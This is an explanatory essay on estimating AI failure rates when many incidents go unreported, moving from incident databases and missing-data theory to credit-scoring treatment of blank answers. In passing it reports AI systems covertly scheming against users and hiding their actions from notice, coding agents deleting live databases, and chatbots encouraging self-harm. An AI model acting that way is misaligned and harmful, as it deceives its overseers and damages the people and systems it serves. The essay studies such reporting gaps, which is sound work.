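# Unreported AI incidents and missing data: can silence be treated as random when estimating failure rates?

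## What is being counted when an AI failure rate is stated?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system caused harm or nearly did. For example, a driverless car hits a cyclist, a coding agent deletes a company's live database, or police go to the wrong man's door because of a face-recognition match. Regulators, insurers and researchers would like to know how often these incidents happen, but most of their evidence comes from incidents that a developer, a user or a journalist chose to report. Statisticians treat the unreported incidents as missing data. The reported incidents are representative if the missing ones are a random draw from all incidents, but they can give a biased estimate if incidents go missing because of what happened in them. Any estimate of an AI failure rate therefore depends on an assumption, stated or not, about why some incidents went unreported.

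Turning incidents into a rate takes a second quantity, exposure: the number of opportunities for an incident, such as conversations, miles driven, or runs of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools). The failure rate is the number of true incidents divided by exposure. True incidents include the ones nobody wrote down, so an analyst never sees that number directly. What the analyst sees is reports. The link between the two is the reporting probability, the chance that an incident which occurred ends up as a report the analyst can see. On average, then:

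expected reports = failure rate × exposure × reporting probability

A low count can come from a safe system, from a little-used one, or from people who keep quiet. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, name the same three ingredients and warn that raw counts from any source run them together. An invented example with two developers shows how badly:

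| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (agent runs) | 10 million | 2 million |
| Failure rate | 20 per million runs | 20 per million runs |
| True incidents | 200 | 40 |
| Reporting probability | 30% | 5% |
| Expected reports | 60 | 2 |
| Reports per million runs | 6 | 1 |

The two systems fail equally often, yet A has thirty times as many reports. Dividing by exposure reduces the gap, but A still looks six times worse because the division doesn't correct for the difference in reporting. More data of the same kind would not help, because counts and exposure together determine only the product of failure rate and reporting probability. B's one report per million runs is equally consistent with a failure rate of 20 per million with 5% reported and a rate of 3.3 per million with 30% reported. Small counts also add noise. If incidents occur independently, a developer who averages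 two reports a year will have none in about one year out of seven.

### The missing denominator

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls driverless cars the one AI domain where the denominator problem largely does not exist, since US regulators require companies to report crashes and the miles driven are also observable. Mengesha and colleagues calculated that reported crashes with injury or property damage fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to about 5.4 in 2025. The number of these reports rose from 537 to 1,021, which could be mistaken for a sign that the technology was getting worse, but the distance driven grew faster, from about 57 million miles to about 187 million.

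The mileage is the less certain of the two figures in that calculation. The industry association's totals do not line up with calendar years, so the researchers filled the gaps using milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and two differing estimates of Waymo's market share. The result is also, strictly, a fall in the failure rate multiplied by the probability of reporting. It amounts to a fall in the failure rate only if a crash in 2025 was about as likely to reach the regulator as a crash in 2024. A legal duty to report makes that plausible for cars, but few other uses of AI have a similar requirement.

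In other areas, exposure itself is hard to measure. Santoro gives the example of hiring, where an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants but nobody counts the individual decisions that AI shapes, so the denominator is unknown. Deepfakes (synthetic video, images or audio of real people) have no agreed unit of exposure, since one could count files generated, people who saw them, or occasions on which they could do damage. In medicine, there are at least three possible units. Suppose a hospital links five injuries in a month to AI, and during that month AI played some part in 1,000 patient encounters, clinicians responded to 4,000 AI recommendations, and the models produced 200,000 outputs, most of which no one looked at. The rate is 5 per thousand encounters, 1.25 per thousand decisions or 0.025 per thousand outputs. All three figures are correct, but rates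 from two hospitals that used different units could not be meaningfully compared.

A denominator that is easy to get can be the wrong one. The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), charts incidents on its front page both in absolute numbers and as a share of all AI news. It reports that this share has fallen even though incidents seem to be getting more media attention. But the denominator measures how much journalists write about AI, so more coverage of chip deals and stock-market flotations would lower the share without making any system safer.

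What counts as one incident in the numerator also varies between catalogues. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit organisation, counts near harm as an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Uber's autonomous cars running red lights. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says an incident must have led to actual harm, and it classes an event that could plausibly lead to harm as a "hazard". A car running a red light without causing harm is therefore an incident in the AI Incident Database but at most a hazard in the OECD's monitor.

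Entries also differ in how many people they cover. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists, among the database's additions in mid-2026, one entry for more than 8,000 users whom the chat platform Discord reportedly banned by mistake and another for a humanoid robot that reportedly kicked a boy. Paeth and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused families of fraud. An editor can file that as one incident or as one per family. Dividing the number of such uneven entries by the number of users or agent runs gives a figure with no clear meaning, even when the number of users or runs is known exactly.

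### From event to database entry

The probability that an incident is reported depends on several steps. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters, all of which an incident must pass to enter a public database.

Before a failure can be counted, someone must be able to detect the harm, which favours sudden events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, lists growing emotional dependence and subtle persuasion as harms that rarely produce a distinct event to report. Someone must then recognise the harm as an AI failure. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathered from posts on the social network X cases of AI systems covertly working against people's intentions, notes that less technical users may see such behaviour and think nothing of it. Finally, someone must make a record, and the record must survive. Santoro points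 out that most electronic health records do not mark which decisions AI informed, so in hospitals the record may never exist.

Disclosure is the fourth filter. The record must reach someone who is willing and free to report it, and professional developers often work under confidentiality rules that stop them from sharing transcripts. Companies also seldom volunteer the information to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 publicly known incidents with the securities filings of the US-listed companies involved, and found that the companies had reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

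After an incident is disclosed, a database still has to capture the report. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, says that journalists cover only some real incidents and that contributors do not submit all of that coverage. Finally, the report has to fit the database's scope. Booth found that since 2023 incidents linked to deepfake video had outnumbered those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) present a newer catalogue of the same name, which covers failures of AI agents and excludes deepfakes.

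The losses multiply across the filters. If nine incidents in ten get through each filter, 53% end up in the database; if half get through each, fewer than 2% do. Some kinds of incident are also more likely to get through than others. At one end of the range, Mengesha and colleagues place a US chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral and draws a statement from its maker. At the other is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone ever identifying the pattern. A single reporting probability for "AI incidents" is therefore an average over kinds of event whose chances of being reported may differ a hundredfold, and the mix of harms in a catalogue can be quite different from the mix in the world.

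The average also changes over time. According to Booth, reports in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, which Atherton attributed partly to closer media scrutiny. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, describes an opposing effect, in which single mishaps stop being news as AI becomes routine. It suggests that this effect probably outweighs the extra attention. If so, a flat count of reports could hide a rising number of incidents.

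### The channels

Reports reach analysts through four main channels. News-based databases are the largest. By mid-November 2026, the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1828, and the OECD's monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards combined. The second channel is voluntary reporting. NASA runs the best-known scheme, for aviation, and Kumar and colleagues cite the scheme's own statement that its reports cannot show how often events happen in total. Mandatory reports go to regulators, who do not publish most of them outside road traffic. In the European Union, for instance, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Companies also publish incidents voluntarily. In September 2026, OpenAI released six cases together with a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what its developers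 intended (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). The number of incidents a company publishes depends on how much it spends on looking for them, so a developer with good monitoring can appear worse than one with none.

The two big databases collect incidents differently. People submit material to the AI Incident Database, mostly news articles, and human editors decide what counts as a separate incident. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932. Most of these contributors were passing on something they had read. The OECD's monitor is automatic. It takes clusters of articles from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. It gathers articles on an event for four days,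 after which a late article is likely to enter as a separate event, which raises the count. The monitor's broad view of what counts as a hazard raises it too. In November 2026 the list included a forecast of job losses in Germany over the next 15 years and Norway's restrictions on new data centres.

Between spring and mid-November 2026, the AI Incident Database grew by roughly 370 entries and the OECD's monitor by about 4,400. Both drew on the same world news, so the twelvefold difference can only come from how they collect reports and which reports they include. Allmendinger and colleagues merged these two sources with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, then removed duplicates and the OECD reports in which no harm had occurred. This left 9,001 incidents from 2016 to early September 2026.

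Editors' choices also shape the human-run database. It added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including a conspicuous group from Kosovo. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated media around an election there prompted a deliberate search of older local press coverage, and warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from June 2021, which was missing from any count made from the database until an editor added it nearly five years later.

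### Blank fields and absent records

Incident data can be incomplete in two ways that need different remedies. One is a blank field in an existing record. Kumar and colleagues' registry holds 487 records of agent failures and demonstrated weaknesses. In 390 of them, the sources do not establish how the system's safeguards performed, and in all 487 the agent's access to its tools is unknown. Blanks like these are common. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 in the AI Incident Database involve an unknown developer, according to Booth, and *AI Hacking Incidents*, a tracker of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, lists no model for 170 of its 289 entries. The analyst at least knows how many blanks there are, and can use the rest of each record (the date, the kind of system, the harm) to judge whether the incomplete records differ from the complete ones. When a source does not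 mention safeguards, Kumar and colleagues code them as "unknown" rather than absent.

An event that nobody disclosed leaves no record, so the analyst has no date or system type to compare and does not know how many such events there are. Most AI incident data have this problem, and filling in the blanks in existing records would not fix it. This is one reason Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate failure rates from their registry, which samples public disclosures. Their other reasons are that the registry has no figures for exposure and that safeguards that worked seldom make the news.

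A list of every opportunity for failure, whether or not anything went wrong, would help. A developer that logs every agent run has such a list. An incident that nobody noticed still has a row in the log, with the outcome column left blank, and a reviewer could check a sample of those rows. *Scheming in the wild* used only public posts. It concludes that the true rate of the behaviour is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, and that it is impossible to tell by how much without the developers' internal monitoring data.

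## What does "missing at random" mean, and can it hold for incidents?

Reviewers of a developer's log can record outcomes only for the agent runs they read, so many outcomes are missing. The reason they are missing determines whether the recorded outcomes are representative of the rest. Statisticians classify the possible reasons with a scheme that goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976).

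### Three kinds of missing data

Let Y stand for everything the log would contain if it had no gaps. It has an observed part, Y_obs, and a missing part, Y_mis. A second variable, M, marks which entries are present. The categories differ in what the probability of M depends on:

- Data are missing completely at random if P(M | Y_obs, Y_mis) = P(M). For example, reviewers pick runs by lottery, so neither the length of a run nor its outcome affects its chance of review.
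- Data are missing at random (MAR) if P(M | Y_obs, Y_mis) = P(M | Y_obs). For example, reviewers prefer long runs, and the log records the length of every run. Among runs of equal length, the outcome makes no difference to the chance of review.
- Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the probability of M depends on Y_mis even after allowing for Y_obs. For example, engineers erase some of the reviews that found an incident.

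The name "missing at random" is misleading, because the observed data can be far from a random sample. Suppose the log holds 1,000 short runs, of which 1% caused an incident, and 1,000 long runs, of which 10% did, so the true failure rate is 5.5%. Reviewers read 100 short runs and 500 long ones, and find one incident in the short runs and 50 in the long ones. Their raw rate is 51 in 600, or 8.5%, which is too high because long runs are overrepresented. But the reviewed runs are representative within each length, so the analyst can recover the 5.5% by applying the 1% rate to all the short runs and the 10% rate to all the long ones.

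This repair fails if engineers erase half of the reviews that found an incident in a long run. The log would then contain 25 incidents among 475 reviewed long runs, a rate of 5.3% instead of 10%, and no one could detect the error from the other columns.

Authors have used the term inconsistently. *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) explains that Rubin's definition concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred. The probability of that pattern must be "the same for all possible values of the missing data". Most later authors require this of every pattern that could have occurred. The statisticians Heitjan and Diggle disagreed over a data set with no gaps, which satisfies Rubin's definition automatically but can fail the stricter one. Confidence intervals generally need the stricter version, since they describe how an estimate would behave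 over repeated samples. A developer that happened to record every outcome in one quarter has therefore not shown that its way of recording is sound.

### When the cause of the gaps can be ignored

Rubin's aim was to find out when an analyst can estimate a quantity without modelling how the gaps arose. Let θ be the failure rate and φ the parameter that governs which outcomes get recorded. A standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the values under which the data in hand would have been most probable. That probability is

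∫ f(Y_obs, Y_mis | θ) × P(M | Y_obs, Y_mis, φ) dY_mis

where the integral runs over all the values that the missing entries could have had. Under MAR, the second factor does not contain Y_mis, so it moves outside the integral and leaves

f(Y_obs | θ) × P(M | Y_obs, φ)

Only the first factor contains θ, so the analyst gets the same maximum-likelihood estimate of θ whether or not they model how the data went missing. Statisticians call such missingness ignorable.

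The argument also requires θ and φ to be distinct, meaning that knowing one must not restrict the other. In Bayesian analysis, the analyst's prior beliefs about them must be independent. This is doubtful for AI developers. A careful developer may well have fewer failures and record a larger share of them. Its recording habits would then be evidence about its failure rate, and an analysis that ignored them would lose that information.

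Even when missingness is ignorable, an analysis can't simply drop the incomplete rows, as the reviewers above did to arrive at 8.5%. It has to include whatever the gaps depend on, which in their case was the length of the run. Seaman and colleagues worry that practitioners misread "ignorable" as general permission to forget that data are missing.

### Why the data cannot settle the matter

The observed data alone cannot show whether data are MAR. Suppose a log of 1,000 runs shows 30 incidents, 570 clean runs and 400 blank rows. One analyst assumes MAR, applies the 5% incident rate in the recorded rows to the blank ones, and estimates 50 incidents in total. This implies that staff recorded 60% of runs regardless of outcome. Another analyst believes that staff recorded only a third of incidents and estimates 90, which implies that they recorded 63% of clean runs. Both accounts predict exactly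 the counts in the log, so no statistical test on it can favour either.

The problem is general, as Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. Any MNAR model fitted to a data set can be split into the distribution of the recorded values for each pattern of gaps, the frequency of each pattern, and the distribution of the missing values given the recorded values and the pattern. The data constrain only the first two. The third comes from the modeller's assumptions, so replacing it with the distribution that MAR implies leaves the fit to the observed data unchanged. Some tests seem to detect MNAR, but their results hold only if the analyst already trusts a particular family of models.

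Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate this with a survey of 2,074 Slovenians taken a month before the plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia. The government wanted to know what share would turn out and vote yes, but many respondents answered "don't know". Among people who answered both the turnout and independence questions, the share was 93%. MAR models gave 88% to 89%, and an MNAR model from an earlier study gave 78%. Estimates from a family of nine models, most of them MNAR, ranged from 74% to 89%. The actual share in the plebiscite was 88.5%.

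They take this as support for using MAR as the main analysis, and the MAR versions of their nine models did all come close to the result. But the plebiscite showed which model was right, and incident data rarely have an equivalent check. The motives also differ, because a respondent loses nothing by answering "don't know", whereas a developer can lose a good deal by reporting an incident.

### Silence when nothing happened

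The log so far has contained clean outcomes as well as incidents, but a reporting system may receive only incidents. In that case, the chance of a report is p after an incident and zero otherwise. Silence then depends on the outcome, because it covers every clean run and a fraction 1 − p of the incidents. An analyst who assumed that the silent runs were missing at random would infer that they were all incidents, because every run with a known outcome was one, and would arrive at an absurd failure rate of 100%. Nil returns, which are filed statements that no incident occurred in a period, would supply some known clean outcomes, but few reporting channels collect them.

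An incident catalogue lists failures but not successes. Machine learning researchers call working with this kind of data "learning from positive and unlabelled data". Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of a database of more than 4,000 proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. It contains no examples of proteins that are not involved, and a biologist asked for some could only answer "all other proteins".

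To make progress, Elkan and Noto assume that the labelled cases are "selected completely at random" from the positive ones. Applied to incidents, every incident has the same reporting probability p, whatever its features x. It follows that

P(incident | x) = P(report | x) / p

Ranking kinds of run by their reporting rates then gives the correct order of risk even if p is unknown, and dividing those rates by p gives the true probabilities. The assumption resembles "missing completely at random", but Bekker and Davis (2018) point out in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* that every negative label is missing, so labels can be missing randomly only among the positives.

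A weaker assumption, "selected at random", allows the probability of reporting to vary with recorded features. If incidents in English-speaking countries are more likely to reach a database, and the country is known for every run, the analyst can in principle correct for this country by country. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, give the example of drug side effects, where a patient's chance of reporting one may depend on age or on social and economic circumstances. If reporting depends on something nobody recorded, even the weaker assumption fails, and Teisseyre et al. write that modelling is then impossible unless the missing predictors become available.

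Neither assumption supplies the value of p, so we still can't tell rare failures from rarely reported ones. Bekker and Davis describe one way to estimate p, which is to find a group of cases that are certainly positive. Suppose a developer's logs show 40 runs in which an agent deleted a live database, and ten of them led to reports. For that group, p is 25%. If incidents are selected completely at random, 25% also applies to all the others. But a deleted database is hard to overlook, so the true figure for less noticeable failures is probably lower.

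Teisseyre and colleagues devised a test of whether cases are selected completely at random. It first estimates which unlabelled cases are positive, then assigns artificial labels at random and checks whether the real labels look different. But the test needs the overall share of positives to determine how many unlabelled cases to treat as positive. For AI incidents, that share is the failure rate, which the analyst is trying to estimate.

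### Is reporting random among incidents?

The useful question is therefore whether, among incidents that occurred, the chance of a report is unrelated to severity, cause and developer once the analyst has adjusted for the recorded features. This is narrower than asking whether the data are missing at random.

Severity probably matters most, and it can make an incident either more or less likely to be reported. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis observe in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) that labelled cases are often the ones that are easier to obtain or more obviously positive. This is true of news-based catalogues, since a death is more likely to make the news than a wrong invoice. Developers may instead report minor failures more readily, because admitting a small bug carries little risk, while admitting a severe failure can bring lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny.

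In a hypothetical example, a developer has 100 incidents, 90 minor and 10 severe, and reports half of the minor ones and a fifth of the severe ones. On average, that yields 45 minor reports and two severe ones, so about 4% of the reports are severe, compared with 10% of all the incidents. In roughly one such batch in nine, the developer would report no severe incidents. If journalists covered the same 100 incidents and picked up 5% of the minor ones and half of the severe ones, they would produce nine or ten reports on average, more than half of them severe.

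The reviewers' figures could be corrected for run length because the log gives the length of every run. The analyst cannot correct for severity in the same way, because nobody has recorded the severity of unreported incidents. So severity is missing because of its own value, which is the defining feature of MNAR.

The cause of an incident can also affect whether it is reported. *Scheming in the wild* describes its sample as skewed towards behaviour dramatic enough to prompt a public post. The better an AI system hides a covert action, the less likely anyone is to report it, and the reported cases don't show how many well-hidden ones there were. In the records of harm to children used in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, every incident reached the databases through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none through a child's own account, so a harm that a child keeps private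 is unlikely to appear.

Reporting also varies by developer. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. In their data, OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet. Heavy use, heavy press coverage and frequent failure could each explain this. An analyst could adjust for company size and language, which are on record, but not for how hard each company looks for its own failures, because that is mostly unrecorded.

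"Selected completely at random" is an implausible assumption for AI incidents in general. "Selected at random" is more defensible within a narrow category that has good records and a legal duty to report, such as driverless car crashes above a set damage threshold.

### Three treatments of silence

Analysts often mix up three ways of handling silence. They can count it as zero incidents. They can scale up the reports as if these were a representative sample, which amounts to assuming selection completely at random. Or they can treat silence as informative and let the reporting probability depend on what happened. Applied to the developer's 47 reports, the treatments give these averages:

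| | Incidents | Severe incidents | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Silence counted as zero | 47 | 2 | 4% |
| All reports scaled up by 1/0.47 | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Reports scaled up separately by severity | 100 | 10 | 10% |

Scaling up corrects the total number of incidents but not the share that are severe, because it multiplies minor and severe reports by the same number. Only the informative treatment gets both right, and it can do so because the example supplies the two reporting probabilities. An analyst who guessed that 40% of severe incidents are reported, instead of 20%, would halve the estimated number of severe incidents.

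Counting silence as zero gives a lower bound on the level of harm, provided the reports are genuine and free of duplicates, but that bound can be extremely low. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many US conversations about suicide or self-harm involved a chatbot that encouraged it or failed to discourage it. Their estimates were about 2.4 million conversations for 2024 and 4 million for 2025, while the OECD's monitor yielded one case and four cases after they removed duplicates and general stories. They based the estimates on OpenAI's figures for how many users show signs of suicidal planning and how often its models respond badly, and assumed that other chatbots and their users behave similarly. Even if that assumption is badly wrong, the gap is enormous. Scaling up the reported cases would not have given a sensible estimate either, because those cases involved death or physical injury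 and most of the conversations presumably did not.

Silence also lowers the probability of an incident without removing it. By a formula of Elkan and Noto's, a run that produced no report was an incident with probability

(1 − p) × failure rate / (1 − p × failure rate)

The absence of a report is weaker evidence that a run had no incident when the developer reports a smaller share of its incidents. Suppose there are 20 incidents per million runs. If each incident has a 30% chance of being reported, the probability that a run without a report had an incident is about 14 per million. If the chance is only 5%, the probability is about 19 per million.

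Trends are easier to estimate than absolute levels. If the reporting probability p stays constant, it cancels when the analyst divides one year's reports per run by another's. Counting silence as zero and scaling up then give the same correct trend, and the analyst doesn't need to know p. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends for this reason. But if p rises from 10% to 15%, an unchanged failure rate looks like a 50% increase. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also points out that public attention tends to grow along with the use of AI. Reports can then rise with usage even if incidents don't, which distorts the relationship between usage and incidents that the analyst wants to measure.

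The trend in reported chatbot cases can mislead. The cleaned count rose from one case in 2024 to four in 2025, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose about 1.7-fold. Conversations about suicide or self-harm roughly tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the estimated rate of harm per conversation fell by nearly half. Dividing the case count by the number of these conversations would instead have shown a rise. The counts are too small to prove much, and the estimate is uncertain too. Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% probability that use grew while the rate of harm fell, and about 10% that both rose.

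Comparisons between groups need equal reporting probabilities, or at least a limit on how unequal they are. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) apply such a limit to databases in which individuals report harm from a particular system, such as a lender's algorithm. Suppose a group makes up 40% of applicants but 70% of reports, which is 1.75 times its share of applicants. If its ratio of reports to actual harm is at most 1.25 times the average, its true risk must be at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. This conclusion depends on the 1.25 limit being correct, and they acknowledge that reporting rates cannot be estimated directly from the reports. They also exclude catalogues of one-off accidents from their method, so it doesn't apply to the news-based AI databases.

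Another approach recovers the ratio of two groups' rates even when neither rate is known. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, developed it for problems such as domestic violence, where doctors diagnose only about a quarter of cases. They assume that there are no false diagnoses, that every true case within a group is equally likely to be diagnosed, and that patients with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition whatever their group. Under these assumptions, if patients with the same symptoms are diagnosed more often in one group than in the other, the difference must come from under-diagnosis.

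For AI, this method could work for comparing groups of users of one system, but it is poorly suited to comparing developers. The third assumption would be that two developers' agents fail equally often when given the same task under the same conditions, which is what a safety comparison is supposed to test. If developer A's agents failed twice as often on every task, the method would attribute A's extra reports to more diligent reporting.

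Treating silence as informative can in principle correct estimates of levels, trends, comparisons and the mix of severities. It requires an assumption about how reporting depends on the unseen incidents, and analysts cannot test that assumption from reports alone. They can use sensitivity analysis, which varies the assumption to show how much the estimate changes. Mengesha and colleagues decline to give an estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Lenders have an easier task with blank answers on loan forms, because they can put the blanks in their own category, the missing bin, and later see which of those borrowers repaid.

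## How does credit scoring turn a blank answer into evidence?

When a loan applicant leaves the income box empty, the lender can look up how often earlier borrowers who left it empty repaid, instead of guessing the income. The blank counts against the new applicant if those borrowers repaid less often than average, and in the applicant's favour if they repaid more often. Credit analysts use a number called the weight of evidence (WoE) to measure how much the blank should count.

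### A codebreaker's measure

Alan Turing worked with the same quantity in 1940 or 1941, while breaking German ciphers. I. J. Good, his main statistical assistant, describes the method in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979). Turing used the factor by which a piece of evidence E multiplies the odds of a hypothesis H. This factor is P(E | H) / P(E | not H), which statisticians now call the Bayes factor. Its logarithm is the weight of evidence, a term the philosopher C. S. Peirce had used in 1878, though Turing did not know this.

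A later survey by Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, gives the example of a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. A six is twice as likely from the loaded die, so each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded. Any other number multiplies those odds by 4/5. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition:

final log-odds = initial log-odds + weight of evidence

Turing used logarithms to base 10 and named the unit the ban, after Banbury, where a printer made the sheets on which the codebreakers entered their scores. A tenth of a ban is a deciban, which Good thought was about the smallest change in evidence a person can perceive. In the die example, a six is worth about +3 decibans and any other number about −1.

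Addition was useful to lenders too. Fair, Isaac & Company, the firm behind the FICO score, installed the first commercial credit scorecards in 1958. Poon (2007) reports in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* that the clerks who used them had no calculators. They could look up numbers for each answer and add them, but multiplying was harder. In the modern scorecard, H is "this borrower will repay" and E is the applicant's answer to one question. Burakov and Sudjianto (2026) point out in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* that the industry's weight of evidence (WoE) is exactly Turing and Good's quantity, although many lenders treat it as a trade formula with no statistical theory behind it.

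### From answers to weights

To build a scorecard, an analyst takes past loans and labels each borrower good (repaid) or bad (defaulted). The analyst then divides the answers to each question into ranges, or bins, and counts the good and bad borrowers in each. For bin j,

WoE_j = ln(share of all good borrowers in bin j / share of all bad borrowers in bin j)

Positive values point to good borrowers. Some authors put the bad borrowers on top, as Burakov and Sudjianto do, which reverses the sign.

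The analyst usually starts with many narrow bins and merges those with similar weights, recalculating the weights along the way. Ahmadov (2023), in *Weight of Evidence Methodology in Logistic Regression with Application in Credit Scoring*, repeats three rules from a standard textbook: each bin should hold at least 5% of the data, no bin should contain only good or only bad borrowers, and missing values should have their own bin.

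Suppose a lender has records of 9,000 good and 1,000 bad borrowers, and 600 of the good ones and 200 of the bad ones left the income question blank. The other rows in this invented table compare the blanks with actual answers.

| Income | Good | Bad | Default rate | WoE | Contribution to information value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under £20,000 | 1,800 | 350 | 16.3% | −0.56 | 0.084 |
| £20,000 to £40,000 | 3,600 | 300 | 7.7% | +0.29 | 0.029 |
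| Over £40,000 | 3,000 | 150 | 4.8% | +0.80 | 0.146 |
| Blank | 600 | 200 | 25.0% | −1.10 | 0.146 |
| All | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10.0% | | 0.406 |

The blanks make up 6.7% of the good borrowers and 20% of the bad ones, so their WoE is ln(0.067 / 0.20), or about −1.10. A borrower picked at random has odds of 9 to 1 of being good. A blank divides those odds by three, which gives 3 to 1, or a default rate of 25%, higher than the rate for the lowest incomes. If the analyst had filled the blanks with an average income, such as £32,000, these borrowers would have been put in a bin with a default rate of 7.7%.

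The last column shows how much each bin adds to the question's information value (IV), which measures how well the whole question separates good borrowers from bad ones:

IV = Σ (share of good in bin j − share of bad in bin j) × WoE_j

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) proves that the information value equals the Jeffreys divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. It is zero only if good and bad borrowers answer in the same proportions. Here the blanks contribute more than a third of the information value, although only 8% of borrowers left the question blank. If the lender recorded only whether the applicant had filled in the box, the information value would still be 0.17.

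An information value of 0.17 counts as strong in the 2025 paper, which uses that label for anything from 0.10 to 0.30. It counts as medium in the same two researchers' 2026 article, where medium starts at 0.10 and strong at 0.30. The researchers advise lenders to treat such cut-offs as rules of thumb. They also warn that an analyst can inflate the information value by cutting the data into tiny bins, which pick up noise.

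### From weights to points

An applicant's answers to different questions overlap. People who leave out their income may also leave out their employer, so adding both weights in full would count much of the same evidence twice. Good notes in his survey that weights simply add up only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both among cases where the hypothesis is true and among those where it is false.

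The analyst therefore replaces every answer with the WoE of its bin and fits a logistic regression:

log-odds of repaying = a + b₁ × WoE(income) + b₂ × WoE(age) + …

When income is the only question, a is ln 9 and b₁ is exactly 1, which reproduces the table. With several questions, the regression typically shrinks the coefficients of those that overlap. *Weight-of-evidence through shrinkage and spline binning for interpretable nonlinear classification* (Raymaekers, Verbeke and Verdonck, 2022) attributes the lasting popularity of logistic regression partly to banking rules that require models to be interpretable as well as accurate. More complex models also bring only marginal gains on this kind of data.

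The last step converts log-odds to points. In MathWorks' *Credit Scorecard Modeling with Missing Values*, a worked example for users of the company's software, a score of 500 means odds of 2 to 1, and every 50 points double the odds. One unit of log-odds therefore equals 50 / ln 2, or about 72 points. A blank income lowers an applicant's score by 79 points compared with an answer whose WoE is zero. If overlap with other questions reduced b₁ to 0.7, the drop would be about 55 points.

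The MathWorks data cover 1,200 customers, some of whom have no recorded age or residential status. A missing age has a weight of evidence of −0.16 and earns 65 points, between the 60 points for customers aged 37 to 39 and the 70 for those aged 40 to 45. A missing residential status has a weight of evidence of +0.03 and earns 74 points, slightly more than owning a home. So a blank in one field can count as mildly unfavorable while a blank in another field of the same scorecard counts as neutral or better.

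Nobody in these data left their income or employment status blank, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a weight for a blank. By default, the software gives no score to a new applicant who leaves either one blank. The lender can instead choose a rule, such as giving the blank the lowest number of points that any answer to that question earns. That rule is a policy decision, since the lender has no evidence about how such applicants repay.

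Some scorecards treat every blank as neutral, even when the lender has past cases to score it from. *A Quadratic Programming Solution to the FICO Credit Scoring Problem* (Hoadley, 2000), a Fair, Isaac technical paper, describes a constraint that fixes the score for "no information" at zero. In the income table, this constraint would give an applicant who left income blank the average odds of 9 to 1, although past borrowers who left it blank had odds of 3 to 1. The lender loses accuracy if the pattern is real, but avoids penalising people for one that is noise or later disappears.

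### When the weight can be trusted

The missing bin works because the lender lent money to people who left their income blank and then saw whether they repaid. Since the lender knows the outcome, it doesn't need to assume that incomes are missing at random, or to know why people left the answer blank. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* cites evidence that people with very high and very low incomes may be especially likely to skip income questions. A missing bin could then mix rich and poor applicants, but its default rate would still be correct for the mixture.

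Even when a lender has a borrower's repayment record, classifying the loan as good or bad takes some judgement. Poon describes how Fair, Isaac's early analysts had to decide how long to follow a loan before calling it good, since a borrower who was still paying might default a few months later. Lenders also disagreed about what counted as bad. Some might count a single missed payment, while others might count only three months without any payment.

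The lender also needs enough cases. Sudjianto and Burakov give the standard error of a bin's WoE as

√(1 / number of good borrowers in the bin + 1 / number of bad borrowers in the bin)

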